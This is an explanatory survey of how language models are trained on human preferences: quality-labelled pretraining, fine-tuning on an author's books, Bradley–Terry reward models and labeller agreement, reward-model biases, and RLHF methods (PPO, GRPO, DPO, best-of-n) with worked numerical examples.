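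The researchers argue that a method that fails on a minimal task will also fail on more complex ones. This seems too strong, because they also expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows, and large models have vast training sets. A model that writes out its reasoning can also choose a punchline before it writes the joke. The researchers did not test such models, but they doubt that writing out ideas one by one is an efficient way to find varied ones.

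### Labelling the training data

The strongest reply to the opening argument is that people can put their judgement into the data. If they choose or label the text well, a model that predicts it accurately will also produce what they value.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gave an early demonstration with labels. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. In the method that worked best, conditional training, they used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the markers and the text together with the usual loss. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" marker. The model had still learned from the bad text, but as an example of what follows the "bad" marker.

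In terms of probability, the marker reweights what the model has learned:

P(text | good) = P(text) × P(good | text) / P(good)

The result depends on the accuracy of the labels. Suppose 5% of the training text is good, and a scorer marks 90% of the good text and 10% of the rest as "good". Then only 32% of the text marked "good" is actually good. This is much better than 5%, but a model that predicted the labelled text perfectly would still produce bad text about two-thirds of the time when given the "good" marker.

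Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training on three tasks involving offensive language, personal information and the style of computer code. In the offensive language task, the average toxicity score of the model's samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Conditional training mostly matched ordinary training on tests of general ability, but it did less well at writing working code and its outputs were somewhat less varied. Removing low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output further from that of a much stronger model. The researchers treated this greater distance as a sign of lost ability.

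They also compared labelling from the start with adding the labels late in training. On personal information, the model that had labels throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better, and a model that received them only for the second half of training scored 0.0018. The early labels made more difference when another model searched for prompts that would trigger unwanted text. The model with labels throughout did as badly after ten rounds of this search as a model with late labels did after one.

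These results show that a model can learn a judgement through prediction training, but the judgements were simple. The scorers detected insults, names and addresses, or badly formatted code, and none assessed whether a paragraph was any good. The researchers also used the same scorers to label the data and to evaluate the outputs, so anything a scorer missed would not have appeared in the results. Korbak and colleagues cite the 2023 technical report on Google's PaLM 2 as a successor to their study. PaLM 2's developers labelled only a fraction of the training data for toxicity and still obtained good results. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which repeats the study's conclusions, also cites the PaLM 2 report.

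### Training on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested literary quality more directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and asked them to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. This part of the study covered 50 authors.

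For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe each one's content, and trained each copy to produce the excerpts from their descriptions. They left out the original passages that the writers had to imitate, so the fine-tuned copies could not have memorized them from the fine-tuning data.

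Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage and chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in literature. The table shows the estimated probability that a reader chose GPT-4o's passage over the human one.

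| Readers and question | Prompted GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| General readers, writing quality | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 52.5% | 80.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the experts' judgements of quality are 11% to 31% before fine-tuning and 52% to 64% after it. The intervals do not overlap, but the first covers all 50 authors and the second only the 30 living ones, so some of the change could come from the difference in authors. General readers already preferred the prompted model's prose, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, while experts agreed much more. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, reports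 a similar reversal. Its experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases against prompted models, but the AI passage in 62% of cases after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that experts disliked. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this relationship. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 1%, which could be due to chance. In written comments, experts complained that a prompted GPT-4o passage used overworked metaphors and explained its own meaning, and they praised the narrative voice of the fine-tuned version.

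The fine-tuned models copied little of their text from the books they imitated. The passage imitating Kazuo Ishiguro had the most overlap, with 10.2% of its words in phrases that also appear in his books, and for five authors there was none. Readers did not always prefer the quality of a passage that imitated an author's style well. Across both groups of readers, 94% of choices favoured the AI version of Ishiguro for style but only 49% for quality. For the imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, the figures were 18% for style and 55% for quality.

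The study does not show that prediction training alone can match expert writers. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on people's preferences, so the 19.3% figure comes from a model that had both kinds of training. Some of the model's clichés may have come from the preference training, which can make outputs more alike. Fine-tuning on books could therefore have added literary skill, undone some effects of the preference training, or both. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not fine-tune a base model on the same books, which would have helped separate these explanations.

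The comparison with human writers is also narrower than the headline result suggests. The writers imitated an author from 20 excerpts, while the model had trained on everything that author had published. A summary of the original passage supplied the events, so the study tested the prose but not the invention of a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues state that the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative on their own. The Brazilian magazine Revista Bula reports that one participant, surprised by the model's humour and irony, pointed out that the texts being judged were excerpts, not a novel. Another said she had worked under time constraints, although the study set no time limit.

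Even with these limits, the result counts against a strong form of the opening argument, in which next-token prediction can lead only to bland prose. The fine-tuning used ordinary prediction, and experts slightly preferred the output to work by trained writers. The argument's second premise was false for the new training set, because typical writing by an admired novelist is worth having. But publishers, critics and readers had selected those novelists over many years, so the model benefited from judgements people had made before training began.

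This approach needs good examples. A model that learns one novelist's books perfectly will write at that novelist's usual standard, without favouring the best pages. For many requests, such as advice about a particular person's problem, there may be no collection of excellent answers to learn from, and writing one is slow and expensive. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either.

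## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Developers can use people's ability to judge outputs without asking anyone to write an ideal answer. They train a reward model to predict people's choices between outputs, and can then use it to score outputs that nobody has judged.

### What a preference is

In preference data, a preference is a record that a particular person, shown outputs A and B for a particular prompt, picked A. In everyday speech, the word also covers several things that this record does not contain.

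- A rating places one output on a scale, such as 4 out of 5. A choice of A over B leaves open whether both were excellent or both were terrible.
- A reason explains the choice. One judge may pick a poem for its rhythm and another may pick it because the rival poem has a spelling mistake, yet the two records are identical.
- A considered judgement is what the judge would conclude after rereading the outputs, checking the facts or talking to someone else. Most records hold a first answer.
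- A benefit is a good effect on someone's life. A person may pick the more appealing of two diet plans and be worse off for following it.

Some recorded choices may not reflect a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people judging greetings or routine facts may have no preference and answer only because they have to. When each output has its own strengths, people may form a preference on the spot, based on whichever quality catches their attention. If judges must choose, an unsure judge's choice is recorded the same way as a confident one's.

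### Why developers collect comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the current form of the method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They wanted to train programs on tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot demonstrate it or define it with a formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Q*bert the program trained on human choices never got past the first level.

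Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores mainly because the comparisons were more consistent. They also used computer-generated answers to test which type was easier for a program to learn from. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, but neither type was consistently better on Atari.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers report that an earlier version of their text task asked labellers (the people paid to judge) for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but the researchers found it hard to tell how well the labellers were doing. Labellers may also use a scale differently, so that a strict one gives a 5 where a generous one gives a 7. Training labellers does not remove such differences. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored answers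 from 1 to 5 after a training session, using a rubric and a reference answer, and gave the same score only 52.2% of the time.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model has to turn choices into scores. Most developers do this with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it in these steps.

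1. Each output has a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

   P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

2. A neural network can more easily produce a score r that may be any number, positive or negative. Writing each strength as p = e^r gives

   P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

3. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

   P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

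Here σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. If the judge does pick A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Over a dataset of N comparisons, the training loss is

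L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the output that the judge picked, y_l the one they rejected, and θ the reward model's parameters. This is cross-entropy again, applied to a choice between two outputs instead of the next token. Each training step pushes the two scores in the direction of the judge's choice, and it pushes harder when the choice was unexpected. In the example, the strength of the push is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 0.69 if the judge picks B.

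The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score instead of a probability for every token. The zero point of these scores is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every output for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Comparing poems with poems and recipes with recipes therefore doesn't settle whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

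### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all outputs for a prompt lie on one scale. If output A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. Real choices can break this rule, and can even form a cycle that no set of three scores can reproduce. For example, a judge might pick A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is friendlier.

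The loss also treats each comparison as independent evidence, but the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were not independent. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and misreading one output can affect eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. Mistakes that many judges share are harder to deal with, because collecting more labels does not average them out.

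A third assumption is that judges differ only by random noise. Suppose half of them always pick a rhyming poem over one in free verse and the other half always do the opposite. The reward model gives the two poems equal scores, as it would if every judge had tossed a coin. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, and for some pairs the judgements were split almost evenly among the available options. Most preference datasets have too few judgements per pair to reveal such a split.

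The model also treats consistent choices as a sign of a large difference in quality. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the correct one, and the fitted scores will be far apart although the essays are almost equally good. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) similarly criticises the standard loss for not distinguishing pairs that differ slightly in quality from pairs that differ greatly. The basic formula also implies that judges almost never make mistakes when the scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

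Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need exact probabilities and only has to put outputs in the right order. That is true when the reward model is used to pick the highest-scoring of several outputs. The argument is less convincing when developers train a generative model to raise its score with a KL penalty, because the size of the differences between scores then affects how far the model moves from its starting point.

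### How a labelling task works

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as labellers, selecting them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. So the labellers who passed were likely to share some of the researchers' judgements already.

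The instructions defined helpful, truthful and harmless outputs and explained how to weigh these qualities against each other. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could reasonably rank the same two outputs in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions, so a recorded preference partly reflects what the developer asked for. Contractors could skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room.

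For each prompt, a labeller rated every output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults, and then ranked the outputs. The interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the ties before training. Christiano and colleagues had kept ties, counting each as half a choice for each clip, and left out only pairs that the contractor could not compare. Dropping a tie discards the evidence that the outputs were about equally good, which would otherwise move their scores closer together.

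Developers check labellers' work in several ways. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could respond. For the 2019 experiments on text, Scale AI sometimes compared its workers' choices with a few labels from the researchers. Even so, when a researcher and a labeller each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Such checks cost money, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor.

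### Labeller agreement and the limit on accuracy

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when they judged the same outputs. A separate group, who supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared, although all these labellers had passed the same screening.

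These reward models therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have done. People often call the agreement rate a ceiling on accuracy, but the true ceiling can be higher. Agreement compares two people who may both have made an unusual choice, while a model can always predict the more popular one. Suppose every labeller independently picks the more popular output with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability

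q² + (1 − q)²

This agreement rate equals 0.726 when q is 0.84, so a model that always predicted the more popular output would be right 84% of the time. But the agreement rate would be the same if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, and in that case no model could do better than about 73%. The ceiling on accuracy lies between these two figures, and finding it requires several judgements per pair.

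*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs, has five judgements per pair. On average, a single designer's choice matched the majority 74.1% of the time. A model that was right on every clear pair and guessed on the close ones would reach 76.7% accuracy. According to the dataset's documentation, accuracy above 78% is suspicious and probably means that test answers leaked into the training data.

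Accuracy of around 70% can be close to the best possible result for a subjective task. Higher accuracy on recorded choices is also weak evidence that a reward model has learned to recognise good work, because a perfect predictor of those choices would also reproduce the labellers' mistakes. Some disagreement comes from such mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but agreement rose to about 95% after discussion. Discussion can bring out a detail that one person missed, though it can also lead people to give way to a confident colleague.

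### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a mistake many judges make in the same direction. They first collected ratings of 900 outputs, mostly from language models, for tasks such as summarising news articles and writing product descriptions. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

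In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller set of outputs themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
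|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer with authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the authoritative ones, but the researchers found the opposite. The cautious answers may have had fewer real errors partly because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

The researchers knew what the experiment was testing, so their own labels are not a neutral standard. Crowdworkers also gave each output its own overall score, though they saw the outputs in pairs. Still, the gap is large, and a reward model can't learn to penalise errors that its judges did not notice. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality, at 0.68. This may be because good answers sound more confident, but a reward model trained on such judgements could learn to reward the confidence itself. Hosking and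 colleagues offer preliminary evidence that this affects trained models. At the same rated quality, answers from Meta's Llama 2, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from the other models in the study, though the models differed in many other ways too.

### What reward models learn besides quality

Reward models also make mistakes that most judges would not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as wordiness and compared models' preferences with those of humans. Across features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The study traces this partly to the training data, where such features are unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers. A reward model that associates length with being chosen can predict many of the recorded choices without assessing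 the content.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to the list of misleading cues. More recent work tries to find such cues without a predefined list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a second model to explain a reward model's scores in words, using tests of how the score changes when the answer changes. Developers can use the explanations to build training data that correct a bias.

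Some of a reward model's leanings come from the language model it started as, not from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated what carries over in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The study scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that one developer's Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while its Llama-based one gave them to versions of "Freedom", although both were trained on the same preference data.

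More broadly, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The effect size was medium. The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the original language models, before any training on preferences. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference was surprisingly durable. One-word answers are an artificial test, so the effect on longer outputs could be smaller. Still, two developers who use the same human choices can end up with reward models that favour different values.

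### Implicit feedback from users

Users also leave evidence of what they think of a chatbot's answers when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, edit a draft before sending it, ask for another version or complain. Much of this is implicit feedback, a by-product of using the system. Even button clicks are voluntary and follow no labelling instructions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out that developers eventually have to convert implicit feedback into an explicit reward signal.

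Users have an advantage over paid labellers because they know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had to guess this from the prompt and may have guessed wrong. A user may also discover later that the code failed or the advice was useless. But a paid labeller has to judge every assigned item and compares outputs side by side, while a user usually sees one output and decides whether to react.

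Clicks are hard to interpret because satisfied and dissatisfied users may click at different rates. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy the user, 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Only 44% of the clicks will be positive. A thumbs-up also has no rejected output to go with it, so it doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry loss without a further step. When a user edits an answer, a developer can treat the edited version as the winner and the original as the loser. But the user may have added a fact that wasn't available to the model, or changed their mind about what to say.

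Public voting sites combine features of both sources. On LMArena, users write their own prompts and vote between answers from two models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a release of about 136,000 such votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. These are true comparisons by the people who asked the questions, but the voters are self-selected and judge by their own standards.

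A user's follow-up message can reveal what was wrong with an answer. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, receives "YES, water is wet", and objects that they had asked for only yes or no. The method calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, with and without the user's objection in the prompt. Training then discourages tokens that become less likely when the objection is included and reinforces those that become more likely. This needs no separate reward model, but it only works if the language model can already interpret the objection.

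Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two collections of real conversations to test whether the content of such messages improves training. Training on the content improved results on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions. A brief complaint may be enough to correct the format of a one-line answer, but it rarely identifies everything wrong with a long one.

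## Training a generative model with the learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use a reward model's scores to train the generative model. They usually start with a fine-tuned model and keep an unchanged copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how far the trained model has moved from its starting point.

### One round of RLHF

RLHF repeats four steps over many batches of prompts.

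1. The model in training receives a prompt and samples an output.
2. The reward model scores the output. With text, the score usually covers the whole output and arrives only after the last token.
3. The program subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the model in training makes the output more probable than the reference model does.
4. An optimisation algorithm changes the model's parameters. It makes the output more probable if the score after the penalty was better than expected, and less probable if it was worse.

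Supervised fine-tuning makes every example more probable. In RLHF the examples are the model's own outputs, and each becomes more or less probable depending on its score. Text consists of separate tokens, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so the algorithm cannot trace the score back through the text to the model's parameters as it could with an ordinary loss. It has to learn by trial and error instead.

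*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the KL penalty. It discourages the model from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Scores are less reliable for unfamiliar outputs, so a model that moves too far from that training data may receive higher scores for worse outputs.

### The objective and its optimum

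For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to output y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference model gives to it. RLHF tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over outputs sampled from the model in training, r is the reward model's score and β is the price of moving away from the reference model. If the model could take on any distribution at all, the best one would be

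π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each output's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all outputs, makes the results add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof, which goes as follows for a single prompt.

1. Written out, the objective is Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].
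2. The reward r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), so the two terms combine into −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).
3. The expression in square brackets equals Z π*(y). Taking Z out of the logarithm turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

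Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. The table shows the best distribution at two values of β.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15, and dividing by 2.15 gives the values in the table. Output C has the highest reward, but B is still slightly more probable because its reference probability is three times that of C. Halving β squares the multipliers, and C then gets about two-thirds of the probability.

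The penalty keeps the model from choosing C every time. At β = 1, a model that always produced C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of ln 10 = 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The reference model gets an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. The optimal model gets an average reward of 1.06 with a penalty of about 0.3, for a total of 0.77. Under the optimal model, every output has the same reward after its own penalty is subtracted. For C this is 2 − ln(0.343/0.1) = 0.77, and for A it is 0 − ln(0.279/0.6) = 0.77, so moving probability from one to the other can't raise the total.

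The formula matches the one for Korbak and colleagues' "good" marker, except that exp(r/β) replaces the probability that a text is good. Both methods reweight what a model has already learned, so an output that the reference model could never produce stays impossible, whatever its reward. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts this property with a training method that widens the gap between their probabilities.

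In practice, training only approaches this optimum. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't freely adjust the distribution for each one, and developers rarely train until the model stops changing.

### PPO

Most early RLHF systems for text used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, to approach the optimum. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is a policy-gradient method. For each token the model sampled, such a method finds the parameter change that would make the token more probable, then multiplies this change by the token's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected.

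In PPO, another network, the value model, predicts the expected score. If it predicts 0.9 for a prompt and the output scores 1.4, the advantage is 0.5, so training makes the output's tokens more probable. An output that scores 0.6 has an advantage of −0.3, so training makes its tokens less probable even though its score is positive. Without this comparison, if the reward model gave only positive scores, training would reinforce every sampled output and would need far more samples to distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

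Sampling is slow, so PPO uses each batch of outputs for several parameter updates. Too many updates on one batch can ruin the model. PPO therefore divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it, and removes the incentive to move this ratio beyond a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. For a token sampled at a probability of 0.10, the training objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this "clipping" as a way to approximate a firm limit on the size of each update with little computation.

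On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with this range averaged 0.82 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result. Without clipping or any penalty the average was −0.39, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping reached 0.74. In RLHF, developers commonly use both clipping, which limits how far the model moves in one round, and a KL penalty, which limits how far it ends up from the reference model after many rounds.

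### GRPO

PPO needs a lot of memory, because the value model is usually about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to train, since it has to estimate the final score at every token while the reward model scores only the finished text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which does without a value model. The program samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares their scores with each other. Output i has the advantage

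Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

and every token in the output gets that advantage. If four outputs score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last output more probable and the first one less probable. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

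Comparing outputs within a group suits reward models, because they also learn from comparisons between outputs for the same prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the differences were. Four outputs that score 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.02 have the same advantages as those in the example, even if the differences are only noise in the reward model. And if all the outputs in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the generative model learns nothing from that group's rewards.

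DeepSeek first tested GRPO on mathematics, where correctness is easier to establish than literary quality. It trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and 51.7% of those in MATH, a harder test. It beat the fine-tuned model it started from on every benchmark in the study, including some in Chinese, although the reinforcement learning used only questions related to the two English tests.

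### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train on people's choices without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works backwards from the optimum derived above.

1. Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model: r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x).
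2. Z(x) is impractical to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model of people's choices uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out of the difference.
3. The probability that a judge picks y_w over y_l is therefore

   σ( β ln[ π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β ln[ π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

4. Replacing π* with the model in training, and taking minus the logarithm, gives a loss that an ordinary optimiser can lower directly on the recorded choices.

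The formula holds in the three-output example. At β = 1, the log-ratio for C is ln(0.343/0.1) = 1.23 and the log-ratio for B is ln(0.379/0.3) = 0.23. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between their rewards, so the predicted probability that a judge picks C over B is 73%. The differences between any generative model and a reference model therefore imply a set of rewards, and the DPO loss fits those rewards to the judges' choices.

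At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the model gives each output in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down. This push has a weight of 0.5 at first, which falls to 0.12 once the implied reward of the chosen output is 2 higher than that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, so it can fall even when the chosen output becomes less probable, if the probability of the rejected output falls by a larger factor.

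In a test with film reviews, an automatic classifier supplied both the preferences and the true reward for positive reviews. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. It also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. A faulty reward model can't explain that result, so PPO must have optimised the reward less effectively.

When judging summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it chose long, repetitive summaries more often than they did unless its prompt included conciseness as a criterion.

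The comparison covered only models with up to 6 billion parameters, and it had no working PPO system for dialogue because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than its base model. In 2024, Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully and found that it beat DPO in tests ranging from dialogue to code. DPO's main advantage is that it is simple and takes little compute.

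DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO and GRPO keep sampling new outputs from the model as it trains. *DeepSeekMath* compared fixed and fresh samples using a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The two did about equally well early in training, but fresh samples gave clearly better results later, when the model differed more from its initial version.

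### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also use a reward model without training the generative model at all. In best-of-n selection, the program samples n outputs from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. An output y comes out on top with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. In the three-output example, best-of-4 returns A with a probability of 0.13, B with 0.53 and C with 0.34. Its average reward is 1.21, with a KL divergence of 0.52 from the reference model. The RLHF optimum with the same divergence has an average reward of 1.26, so best-of-4 comes close.

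Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, if no two outputs tie, it multiplies an output's reference probability by n Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the fraction of reference samples that score lower. With n = 4, an output that scores higher than 99% of samples becomes almost four times as likely, and a median one becomes half as likely. No output can become more than n times as likely, whereas the factor exp(r/β) has no such limit.

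A widely used formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this is only an upper bound. For the example, the formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.52. The bound rises slowly, to 3.17 at n = 64, so even many samples move the output distribution only a limited distance.

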